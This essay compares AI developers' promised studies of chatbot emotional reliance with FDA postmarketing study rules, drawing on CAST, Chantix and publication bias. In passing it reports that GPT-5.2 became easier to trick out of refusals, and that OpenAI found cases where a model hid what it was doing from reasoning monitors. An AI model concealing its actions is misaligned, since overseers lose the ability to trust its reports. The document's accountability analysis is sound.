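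For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI renamed its main measure the "safe completion rate" and extended it to the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations.

The scores in the table do not show a single trend over time, because OpenAI changed the test between GPT-5.2 and the 2026 models. It also revises its policies, graders and conversations over time. In both the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones unless they appear in the same table. A reader can use the scores to compare a model with its immediate predecessor, but not to tell whether ChatGPT handles emotional reliance better than it did a year ago.

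Outsiders cannot easily check the tests either. In a blog post named after OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, the software developer Willison complained that the document contained "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests cover beyond the names of the categories.

### A surrogate that misled doctors

Readers could use scores of a model's replies to estimate its effects on users' lives if those scores worked as a surrogate measure, as blood pressure does for strokes. Surrogate measures can fail, and medicine has a well-known example.

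In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. The researchers first tried a drug on each patient and admitted only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly gave these patients either that drug or a placebo.

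Debra Echt and colleagues published the results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had improved the measurement but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could themselves cause a fatal heart rhythm disturbance.

The doctors were right that extra heartbeats predicted death. But a warning sign can predict an outcome without causing it, and a treatment that removes the sign may do harm in some other way. To show that a surrogate works, researchers have to change it on purpose and check that the outcome changes too. Trials of several kinds of drug did this for blood pressure, and showed that lowering it prevented strokes.

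### Are reply scores a surrogate?

Nobody has yet shown that better scores for model replies on emotional reliance lead to better lives for users. In 2025, Phang and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone could find measures of single conversations that correlate with long-term effects on users.

Kirk and colleagues showed in trials that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot and was lower with the warmest version, which many people seem to have found off-putting. A test that penalized blatant declarations of affection would therefore score the warmest version worst, even though the moderately warm one produced more attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

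The OpenAI and MIT trial contains a result a little like that of CAST. Fang and colleagues analysed the chatbot's messages and found that the text version was more empathetic than either voice version and more often reminded users of the value of human connection. OpenAI's later tests reward this kind of encouragement. Yet for the same amount of use, people in the text groups finished the trial lonelier and more dependent than people in the voice groups. This shows that one cannot assume such reminders work, but it doesn't prove that they backfire, because the differences were tiny, the analysis was exploratory, and typing differs from speaking in many other ways.

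A reply that passes the grader may not have the intended effect on the user. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to someone who prefers talking to AI. The model says that it wants to add to the good things people give the user, not replace them. It also says that it is available at any time, and ends by asking what makes talking to it easier than talking to people. The grader would pass this reply whatever the user did next. A lonely user could take it as kind advice and ring a friend, or he could answer the question and stay for another hour, feeling that no friend had ever been so considerate.

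Developers have a strong defence for scoring replies, because replies matter in themselves and not only as a stand-in for effects on users. It is wrong for a chatbot to urge a teenager to drop her friends, even if she ignores it. The extra heartbeats in CAST, by contrast, mattered only as a sign of risk, and most patients had not noticed them. Replies are also the part of the problem that developers control directly. A developer can decide whether its chatbot tells a user that he doesn't need friends, but not whether he has any.

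There are also good practical reasons to measure a model's replies rather than its effects on users. Signs of reliance are so rare that a test release to 10,000 people would include about 15 users who showed them, and few of those would receive a bad reply. OpenAI therefore warns that its measurements from such releases have wide error bars. An offline test, by contrast, can include a thousand hard conversations and be run before anyone uses the model. Trials are also slow relative to how often models are released. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, so a 28-day trial that began when GPT-5.1 launched would have finished just as OpenAI replaced the model.

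This is a convincing argument for running the tests and for delaying a model that fails them. It does not justify treating a higher score as evidence that users are less dependent or less lonely. The tests measure the model's replies, and finding out how those replies affect users would still require data from the users themselves.

OpenAI is well placed to test whether its scores predict effects on users, because it already compares model versions on live users before launch. It could recruit volunteers, randomly assign them one of two versions with clearly different scores, and have them answer the 2025 trial's questionnaires at the start and again after six months. To detect an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 6,300 people to finish in each group. Each group would be more than six times the size of the entire 2025 trial,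 but a tiny fraction of the more than 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week by late 2025. Recruiting mainly heavy users would make the study more informative, since both the 2025 trial and its companion study found more signs of attachment among people who used ChatGPT more.

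## What makes a promise of further study checkable

If OpenAI announced such a trial, readers would have few ways to learn whether the company finished it. The same used to be true of many follow-up studies of medicines. Before 2008, these studies were largely voluntary in the United States. Drug companies had yet to start more than half of the studies the FDA was expecting, over a thousand in all, according to the radio station WRVO (2013). Congress then gave the agency power to order studies, and the orders include dates that outsiders can check.

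### Orders and agreements

A postmarketing requirement is a study that the law obliges a company to carry out after approval. A postmarketing commitment is a study that the company agrees to in writing but has no legal duty to do. The distinction dates from a 2007 law, in force since March 2008, which added section 505(o)(3) to the main US drug statute. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* gives the three purposes for which the agency can order a study under that section:

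- to assess a known serious risk of the drug
- to assess signals of a serious risk
- to identify an unexpected serious risk, when the available data indicate the potential for one

The first two purposes correspond roughly to the identified and potential risks in a European risk management plan. The third is narrower than "missing information", because the FDA can order a safety study only if data point towards a possible harm. It can issue an order years after approval if it learns of new safety information. Other laws let it require studies in children, or studies to confirm the benefit of a drug it approved early.

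Studies that do not meet the legal criteria generally remain commitments, and many have little to do with patients. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* (Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) examined 331 commitments that companies made when the FDA approved their new drugs between 2009 and 2012. Only 33 (10%) called for a new clinical trial, and most of the rest concerned manufacturing and product quality.

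### Dates, labels and fines

For each study, the company's schedule gives the dates when the company will send the FDA the final protocol (the detailed plan of the study), complete the study, and submit the final report. The company must also report its progress every year and explain any problems. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* defines seven labels for a study's status.

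| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The study has not begun, and its start date has not passed |
| Ongoing | The study is on or ahead of schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind schedule |
| Terminated | The company stopped early and has not submitted a final report |
| Submitted | The FDA has the final report |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has confirmed in writing that the company met its obligation |
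| Released | The FDA has excused the company, for instance because the study is no longer feasible or useful |

A company cannot declare its own study fulfilled. The FDA also generally judges lateness against the original schedule, even when it accepts the reason for a delay, so a company cannot make a late study count as on time by negotiating a new deadline. Some studies in children are an exception.

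Anyone can search these labels in an online database, which the FDA updates every quarter. Its main flaw is that entries disappear a year after a study closes, so a doctor who looks up a study that closed three years ago cannot tell whether the company did the work or the FDA excused it. Wallach and colleagues also searched archived copies of the database and still found no recent or final status for 12 of 27 trials that companies had to report on.

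A drug company that misses a deadline for a safety study the FDA ordered under section 505(o)(3) breaks the law unless it has good cause. Before adjustment for inflation, the statute allows fines of up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million in total if the violation continues after a warning. The FDA must also announce on its website when a company misses its deadline for completing a study, and whether the agency found the company's reason unsatisfactory, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

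*FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the FDA did not fine anyone for failing to meet a postmarketing requirement in its first ten years with these powers. A search of the agency's warning letters since 2012 found one on the subject, sent to Merck about a late study of two diabetes drugs. The agency said it first gives companies a chance to correct the problem voluntarily. Industry advisers quoted in Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* said it had also never forced a drug off the market over an unfinished study.

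### Chantix, from approval to result

The FDA approved Chantix (varenicline), Pfizer's pill for quitting smoking, in May 2006. Over the next few years it received reports of depression, hostility and suicidal thoughts among people taking the drug. The reports could not show whether Chantix caused these symptoms, because quitting nicotine can also cause low mood and irritability. In July 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and ordered a trial.

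Recruitment began in late 2011. The researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness, to Chantix, the drug bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. Robert Anthenelli and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in April 2016. Among people without a psychiatric history, 1.3% of those taking Chantix had moderate or severe psychiatric symptoms, compared with 2.4% of those taking the placebo. Among people with that history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

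A count of symptoms among people taking a drug means little without a comparison group, and the same is true of loneliness among chatbot users. Among trial participants with a psychiatric history, 67 on Chantix had symptoms, which would have looked alarming without the count of 50 on the placebo.

The trial's results were published nearly seven years after the order, and in that time some smokers may have avoided a useful drug because of the warning. Without the order, a company might have responded to the reports more cheaply, such as by surveying satisfied customers.

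### The European register

In the European Union, a drug's risk management plan lists the company's planned studies and their due dates. The regulator can impose a study as a condition of approval (category 1) or as a specific obligation when it approves a drug on unusually limited evidence (category 2). Category 3 covers other studies that the plan requires. EU law requires companies to post the protocols and results of category 1 and 2 studies in a public register, now called the Catalogue of real-world data studies. The European Medicines Agency only recommends doing so for all other studies.

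The register therefore lets readers compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure. BMJ Group's *Many post-authorisation studies fail to comply with public disclosure rules* (2026) describes an analysis of studies that companies and others registered between November 2010 and February 2024. The table combines categories 1 and 2.

| Type of study | Protocol posted | Results posted, if finished |
|---|---|---|
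| Imposed by the regulator (disclosure compulsory) | 97 of 145 (67%) | 78 of 87 (90%) |
| Other studies in an EU plan | 419 of 625 (67%) | 304 of 401 (76%) |
| Studies only in a plan outside the EU | 87 of 129 (67%) | 56 of 81 (69%) |
| Studies in no plan | 715 of 1,292 (55%) | 547 of 853 (64%) |

Results were much more often available where the law required them, though some of that difference may come from the closer attention regulators pay to studies they have imposed. Protocols were not noticeably more available where the law required them than for other studies in a plan, and a third of the required protocols were missing. Missing protocols matter because a company that keeps its protocol private can change the question after seeing the data. If a survey found that users saw less of their friends but felt slightly more cheerful, the company could report the cheerfulness as though the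 survey had been about that from the start.

### How often companies finish

After the new law, the US backlog of studies not yet started fell to 775 between 2007 and 2011, and the number of studies that companies had fulfilled nearly doubled, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) used federal records to follow 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, 54% were complete, 25% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% had not started. One order required Indivior to study whether Suboxone, its treatment for opioid dependence, caused a particular heart problem. According to a Reuters report on the findings carried by The Rheumatologist, Indivior had more than a year to submit a protocol and five years to complete the trial. By July 2017 it had apparently not submitted the protocol.

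Another order required Novartis to test a lower dose of Gilenya, its multiple sclerosis drug. More than six years after approval, Novartis had not finished the trial, because it had trouble recruiting patients. It had meanwhile reported $2.8 billion in sales, and the maximum fine of $10 million would have been less than 0.5% of that.

FDA officials disputed the analysis by Woloshin and colleagues because it mixed commitments with requirements and counted as "not started" some studies that might have begun and then stopped. By their count, 88% of requirements were on schedule.

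Both figures can be right. Suppose a company has ten open requirements, of which eight are new and not due to start until next year, and two are overdue. It is on schedule with 80% of its studies and has finished none of them. In the FDA's latest report, 70% of the 1,636 requirements open on September 30, 2024 were on schedule, but more than half of those on schedule had not begun. Finished studies also drop out of the count, so the on-schedule share is little evidence that companies complete their studies or that they don't.

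Following all the studies that date from one year is more informative. The table does this for the US government's 2018 financial year, which ended in September 2018, so companies had had at least six years to work on the studies.

| Status in September 2024 | Requirements (316) | Commitments (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Submitted, awaiting the FDA's decision | 6% | 6% |
| Pending or ongoing | 15% | 2% |
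| Delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Released | 20% | 13% |

Companies had fulfilled twice as large a share of their commitments as of their requirements. This doesn't show that voluntary promises work better than orders, because the two cover different kinds of studies. Companies can decline a commitment they don't expect to keep, and the commitment trials that Wallach and colleagues found had a median length of under two months. Requirements include many studies in children, and 41% of those still open were behind schedule or had stopped early, compared with 25% of open safety studies ordered under section 505(o)(3).

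The reporting system itself has gaps. Of 750 annual progress reports due in the 2024 financial year, 101 (13%) did not arrive that year.

### Finished but unpublished

A company can satisfy the FDA without making its findings public, because the final report goes to the agency. In *Postmarket studies required by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2018), Joshua Wallach and colleagues traced 437 requirements for drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012. Of 65 completed cohort studies, registries and clinical trials, 47 (72%) had public results by November 2017. The results typically appeared about four years after approval. The share was similar for the commitment trials in the 2019 analysis, at 22 of 29 (76%), though only 14 had appeared in a journal.

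The orders were also hard to check because their public descriptions were brief, with a median of 44 words. For 89% of the clinical trials, the description omitted how many patients the company had to enrol, and for 60% it did not make clear what outcome the trial would measure. Under an order that vague, a company could run a trial too small to find anything and still appear to have complied.

More recent results look better. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes an analysis by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues of 88 trials for drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023. Companies had completed 76 of the trials (86%) and made the results of 67 of those public (88%). These figures probably overstate how well the system as a whole performs, because 88 trials over eight years is a small selection compared with the 316 requirements the FDA set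 in the 2018 financial year alone. Results were public for only 75% of the safety trials, compared with 94% of those testing whether a drug worked.

The FDA also expects more than disclosure. In March 2026 it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to post trial results, after an internal analysis found none posted for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results.

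### A six-part checklist

The strengths and failures of these systems suggest six things to look for in any promise of further study.

1. The question. It should be possible for the answer to embarrass whoever asks. "Does Chantix cause more psychiatric symptoms than a placebo?" meets this standard, while "We will explore the drug's effects on mood" does not. Even an order from a regulator can fail here, and Herder (2019) notes evidence that required studies often miss the questions of greatest clinical importance.
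2. The method. Readers need to know who will take part, how many people, what the researchers will measure and what they will compare it with. The 44-word descriptions usually left out at least one of these.
3. Who is responsible. An FDA order applies to a particular company. Within an AI developer, the promise should also name a person or post, because a study that belongs to "the research community" belongs to nobody.
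4. The date. Separate dates for the protocol, the end of the study and the report allow outsiders to notice a delay years before the final deadline. The original dates should stay visible after any change.
5. Where the result will appear. The promise should name a public place and cover every possible result, including an unwelcome one. The page should also stay up, unlike the FDA's entries for closed studies.
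6. What happens if the result does not appear. This could be a fine, a public notice or a limit on the product.

The sixth part, the penalty, is the hardest to judge from the drug record. The FDA went at least a decade without using its power to fine companies, yet the backlog shrank. Companies may comply partly because they will need the same agency's approval for their next drug. An AI developer has no such regulator, so it would have to choose its own penalty and announce it in advance.

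A promise can cover all six parts in one paragraph. The maker of an always-on assistant might write:

> Does using our assistant every day for six months lead adults who live alone to see their friends less? We will recruit 12,600 volunteers and randomly assign half to receive the assistant immediately and half six months later. We will ask everyone how often they see friends, at the start and at the end. Our head of user research is responsible for the study. We will publish the protocol by March 1, 2027, finish by December 1, 2027, and post the results in a public study register by March 1, 2028, whatever they show. If we miss a date, we will announce it on our home page within a week and accept no new users until we have completed the overdue step.

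Few companies would volunteer for the penalty in that last sentence, but a promise with a weaker penalty would still be far easier to check than a statement that the company "intends to study" the subject.

Sometimes dropping a study is the right decision. Patients may refuse to enrol, a better treatment may make the question pointless, or an AI developer may withdraw the model it meant to study. The FDA had released companies from 20% of the study requirements dating from 2018. Woloshin and colleagues wanted the agency to publish its reason for each release, so that outsiders could tell whether the study was impossible or just inconvenient. A published reason is even more important when an AI developer abandons a study of its own product, because the developer is releasing itself from its own promise.

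## Whether AI developers published the studies they promised

No regulator keeps a list of the studies that AI developers have promised, so finding out whether a developer published one means comparing its old documents with new ones. OpenAI is the easiest developer to check because it has made at least five public promises about emotional reliance since August 2024 and it dates its system cards.

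The search for outcomes covered OpenAI's later system cards, its posts on mental health, and the two studies it published with the MIT Media Lab. For most cards from October 2026 on, the search covered only the contents lists, which name the tests but give no results or explanations. It did not cover academic databases or every post on OpenAI's website. "Nothing found" in the table means that the search found no answer in the sources it covered. OpenAI may have done the work without publishing it, or published it elsewhere.

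| Promise | Made | Parts of the checklist met | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study emotional reliance, and how voice combined with other features may drive behaviour | August 8, 2024 | None | Two studies, March 2025 | Answered a narrower question |
| Set and share reliable benchmarks on emotional dependency | August 7, 2025 | A loose date ("soon") | Scores on October 27, 2025; an open mental health benchmark on September 23, 2026 | Answered a narrower question |
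| Test emotional reliance before future model releases | October 27, 2025 | Method and date | Scores in at least four later cards | Answered the question, where confirmed |
| Investigate GPT-5.1's performance on emotional reliance | November 12, 2025 | None | Scores for the next models, December 11, 2025 | A benchmark took the study's place |
| Investigate why offline and online tests disagree | August 6, 2026 | The question | No explanation by December 5, 2026 | Nothing found |

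OpenAI made all five promises in its own name, so the company is responsible for them, but it did not name a responsible person or team. It set no consequences for breaking the promises, and it never committed to publishing the results no matter what they showed.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in the same GPT-4o card. It reported tests in five African languages and wrote that its outside partners would discuss them in more detail, with results for other models and possible improvements. The three partners it named posted a paper on the benchmark, called Uhura, that December. This promise was easier to keep because much of the data already existed, but readers also knew whom to ask and what to look for.

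### What the March 2025 studies left open

OpenAI published its two studies about seven months after the GPT-4o card, whereas the Chantix trial took seven years. It included unfavorable findings, such as the link between heavy use and loneliness. But the studies covered only some of the concerns raised in the card.

The card called for research over longer periods, but neither follow-up ran longer than the testing that had prompted the concern. The trial lasted four weeks and the study of heavy users three months, while outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for almost four months, from early March to late June 2024.

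OpenAI had also promised to study how the "deeper integration" of its products' features with voice might affect people. It had named memory and the ability to complete tasks as possible causes of dependence. The trial varied the voice and the topic of conversation, but not memory or tools. To test the effect of memory, OpenAI would have had to give some voice users a chatbot with memory and others one without it.

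The trial only partly addressed the concern about human contact raised in the card. Participants reported how much they socialized, but because they all used ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether it had replaced any human company. Nobody measured whether users had started to interrupt other people more often.

OpenAI had wanted both independent academic research and internal studies, but the resulting work was a mix of the two. MIT researchers ran the trial jointly with OpenAI, whose product they were testing, and the study of heavy users depended on records that only OpenAI holds. Such company involvement is probably unavoidable in research on real conversations.

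The verdict "a narrower question" seems fair, because the effects of using a chatbot with a long memory every day for a year are still unknown.

### The benchmark that OpenAI promised

A year after the GPT-4o card, OpenAI promised a way to measure emotional dependency instead of a study of it. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes emotional dependency as hard to measure, partly because it is very important but appears to be rare. OpenAI said it was asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers to comment on its definitions and methods. It wanted to "set and share reliable benchmarks" and expected to say more soon.

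OpenAI published its October addendum 81 days after promising results "soon", and presented it as the product of that work. More than 170 mental health experts had contributed. OpenAI had set a benchmark, but it shared only the scores and a one-sentence description of the emotional reliance test, which isn't enough for another developer to run the test on its own chatbot. In the accompanying post, OpenAI described the evaluations it had built with clinicians as ones "we use internally".

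OpenAI released an open benchmark eleven months later. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of realistic mental health conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, and it wanted to cover ordinary situations too, such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress. The benchmark covers mental health conversations in general, so attachment to the chatbot is at most one part of it. Like the earlier tests, it grades the model's replies, not what happens to users afterwards.

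The GPT-5 card contains another promise that is much easier to check. After the model did worse than its predecessor on several tests, OpenAI said it would follow up with improvements, particularly on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. According to the October addendum, the share of acceptable replies between the August 15 and October 3 versions rose from 78.5% to 91.0% on sexually exploitative content, but only from 78.0% to 79.1% on threatening hate speech.

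Anyone can make that comparison quickly, and it shows why a developer might prefer to promise benchmarks. The developer can retrain a model until its score improves, usually within weeks, whereas a study of users takes months and may reveal a problem that retraining can't fix.

### Testing before every release

In October 2025, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance to its "standard set of baseline safety testing for future model releases". Of the five promises, this one comes closest to being checkable, because the test already existed and each new model release serves as a deadline.

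OpenAI promised to run the test, but it didn't promise to publish the score or to hold back a model that did badly. A system card without a score therefore wouldn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The first release after the pledge was GPT-5.1, sixteen days later. OpenAI ran the test on both versions before deployment, found that both did slightly worse than the models they replaced, and released them. It could point out that GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5, and that one of the two versions had improved in real conversations.

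The later cards are harder to summarize because OpenAI changed the test. By August 2026 the test used simulated conversations covering mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance together, and OpenAI included the same kind of test in the Astra card. The contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, include it by name. The search did not show whether the test appears in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking card, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) or *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

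| Release | Emotional reliance tested? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 | Yes | Scores in the card |
| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | Yes | Scores in the card |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, 2026 | Unconfirmed | The card uses the same set of tests that included emotional reliance in 2025 |
| GPT-5.6, July 9, 2026 | Unconfirmed | |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 6, 2026 | Yes | Scores in the card |
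| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Yes | Scores in the card, for adults and under-18s |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna update, October 7, 2026 | Probably | Simulated mental health conversations in the contents list |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 26, 2026 | Probably | Simulated mental health conversations in the contents list |
| GPT-6.2, November 17, 2026 | Unconfirmed | |

The table omits the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 models and some smaller releases. An unconfirmed entry is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the test. In every card where the results could be checked, OpenAI had kept its promise.

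It is less clear which releases the pledge covers. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety documents, lists cards for an image generator and for a classifier that detects child abuse images, and nobody would expect an emotional reliance score for the classifier. Some releases have no card to check, such as the Pro version of GPT-5.4, which the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover.

A more important gap is that the pledge did not cover the always-on agents called dots. OpenAI released them without a new test, which was consistent with a pledge about models because dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already tested. A pledge to test each new product as well as each new model would have covered them.

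### Two investigations

In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 had done slightly worse on emotional reliance. It said that it was "further investigating" and would improve the models' behaviour and update its safeguards where needed. A reader might expect to learn why the result was worse. Training may have made the model warmer, the grader may have misjudged some replies, or the drop may have been noise.

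The GPT-5.2 card appeared 29 days later. In its account of these tests, OpenAI reports an improvement over GPT-5.1 but does not say why the earlier scores were lower. The company may have found and fixed the cause, or the next round of training may have raised the scores for unrelated reasons. Users benefit either way, but OpenAI would know how to prevent the problem from recurring only if it had found the cause.

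In the same card, OpenAI explains other results more fully. GPT-5.2 Instant had become easier to trick out of its refusals, and OpenAI reported that some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes while the rest seemed to reflect a real decline in one category. It also manually checked the failures on a test that used images related to self-harm and concluded that they were false alarms. In April 2026, OpenAI added a long section on whether the model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. It attributed one falling score largely to a probable fault in the test and another to real cases in which the model hid what it was doing.

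There was no similar analysis of emotional reliance, although it would have involved much the same work of reading the failed replies and sorting them by cause.

The August 2026 promise was about a different question. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lower than its predecessor in simulated conversations but had not given real users more bad replies, and it was unclear why. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and "investigate the disparities".

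The new model looked worse than the old one in OpenAI's simulations but no worse in its online tests. If the simulations are right, the online tests are missing bad replies to people in distress. If the online tests are right, much of what OpenAI publishes about emotional reliance provides little information about real users. In November 2025, OpenAI partly explained a similar conflict by describing its offline tests as close to a worst case. That explains why scores are lower in the simulations, but not why only the simulations showed a decline between models. The online tests may have been too small to detect the change.

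The search found no explanation. Four months is not long, and because OpenAI set no deadline, nobody could call the investigation late even if it took much longer.

### Promises by other developers

For the other large developers, the comparison is based on a few prominent promises, not a full reading of their documents. None of these promises concerns emotional reliance.

In June 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not studied whether supportive conversations with Claude lead to dependency, but it did not promise to do so. *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led paper from January 2026, rated signs of attachment and reliance in transcripts. It did not follow anyone over time, so it does not show whether these conversations lead to dependency. Anthropic did keep a promise about its Economic Index, a report on which kinds of work people use Claude for. When it launched the index in February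 2025, it said it would repeat the analysis regularly, and it published further editions in March 2025, September 2025 and January 2026. The index cannot show whether anyone lost a job, however, because it only measures how people use Claude.

xAI made a promise with a date. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, it and 15 other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. In February 2025 xAI released a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and the press reported it. xAI published the framework in August. The company was about three months late, but outsiders could say so on the day, which nobody can do for any of OpenAI's investigations.

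Google had agreed to publish safety reports with its significant new models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without one. Google said the model was still experimental and that it would publish a report with the full release. It published a model card about three weeks after the March launch. Many people were already using the model by then, so calling it experimental did little to justify the delay.

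Meta's record is best documented for its social networks, and mostly concerns studies that it did not publish.

### The White House commitments

Google's promise was one of eight voluntary commitments that seven large American developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Two of the commitments concern anticipated harms. One was to publish reports on significant new models that discuss societal risks, "such as effects on fairness and bias", and the other was to prioritize research on the societal risks of AI. In its introduction to the GPT-4o card, OpenAI cites the commitments as one reason for publishing it.

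The commitment on reporting is fairly easy to check, since a report either appears with a model or doesn't. The commitment on research is almost impossible to check, because a company could say it prioritizes bias whether it has two researchers working on it or two hundred. Neither commitment mentions emotional reliance, so a developer could keep both without studying it.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in 2025, using a detailed rubric for each of the eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

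Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero, so the low figure for model weight security probably reflects secrecy as well as neglect. The researchers conclude that companies making public commitments should also publish evidence, which others can verify, that they have kept them.

OpenAI's high score is compatible with its mixed record on emotional reliance, because companies earn points under the rubric for publishing reports and research across many subjects, and OpenAI publishes a lot. A high score doesn't mean the company has answered any particular question it raised.

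### Research that stayed inside the company

The evidence so far concerns studies that companies announced. Companies also run studies they never announce, and outsiders normally learn of these only through leaks, former employees or lawsuits.

The most relevant example is a Meta study called Project Mercury. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to study what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then cancelled further work and did not publish the result. They quote one employee who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another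 who compared staying silent about it to what the tobacco industry did.

Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He also said that for over a decade Meta had listened to parents and made real changes to protect teenagers. The plaintiffs chose which passages to quote, and the underlying documents were not public when Reuters reported on them.

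Stone's objection has some merit. Participants know they have given up Facebook, so their expectations may affect how they say they feel. But every study of this kind has the same weakness, and Meta could have published Project Mercury with that caveat. Meta helped run a similar study that was published. Before the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for six weeks and compared them with people who deactivated it for one week. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that the longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, a small effect.

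Current and former Meta employees made a similar complaint in September 2025 about research on the company's virtual reality products. They told the US Congress that company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety. Meta called this a false narrative built on a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022. Meta could have approved that many studies and still blocked others.

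OpenAI has faced the same accusation over its research on jobs. *Wired* reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the company had become reluctant to publish work on the economic damage AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied internally that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the company bringing AI into the world it should also build solutions. A spokesman told *Wired* that the team does rigorous work, including on where disruption may arise.

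These allegations concern economic research, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has suppressed a study of emotional reliance. Its system cards often include unfavorable results, such as GPT-5.1's lower scores. But a finding that ChatGPT makes people lonelier or puts them out of work would reflect badly on the whole business, not just on one model for a few weeks, as a low score does.

### Publication bias and trial registration

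Publication bias occurs when researchers or companies publish welcome results more readily than unwelcome ones. The published studies can then give a wrong overall picture, even if each one is reported honestly.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured the effect for antidepressants by comparing journal articles with the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 appeared as the FDA had judged them. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. The drugs still worked on average, but they looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

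Turner could find the unpublished trials because companies had to report them to the FDA, but nobody outside an AI developer holds a full set of its studies.

Trial registration is the main remedy. Before the first patient enrols, researchers record the trial's design and main outcome in a public database, so anyone can see if the results never appear. Registration also makes it hard to change the main outcome afterwards. If a developer surveys its users on 20 unrelated aspects of wellbeing and its chatbot affects none of them, there is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) that at least one will show a significant benefit by luck, by the usual statistical standard. A developer that had not said in advance which outcome mattered could publish only that one.

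Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials and name their main outcome in advance, 2 (8%) did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things may have changed over the same years, such as the quality of the standard care that new treatments had to beat.

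AI developers can register studies of their users, because several public registers accept research of any kind, but they have less reason to do so than drug companies. Medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required it for most drug trials after the earliest phase. Drug companies want their trials in good journals because doctors read them. OpenAI publishes mostly on its own website, so a journal's refusal to publish an unregistered study would affect it little.

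Registering everything a developer tries would also be impractical. Companies constantly test different versions of their products on users, and thousands of entries about details such as button colours would not be useful. The requirement could be limited to studies that measure users' health, relationships or state of mind, which would have included Project Mercury.

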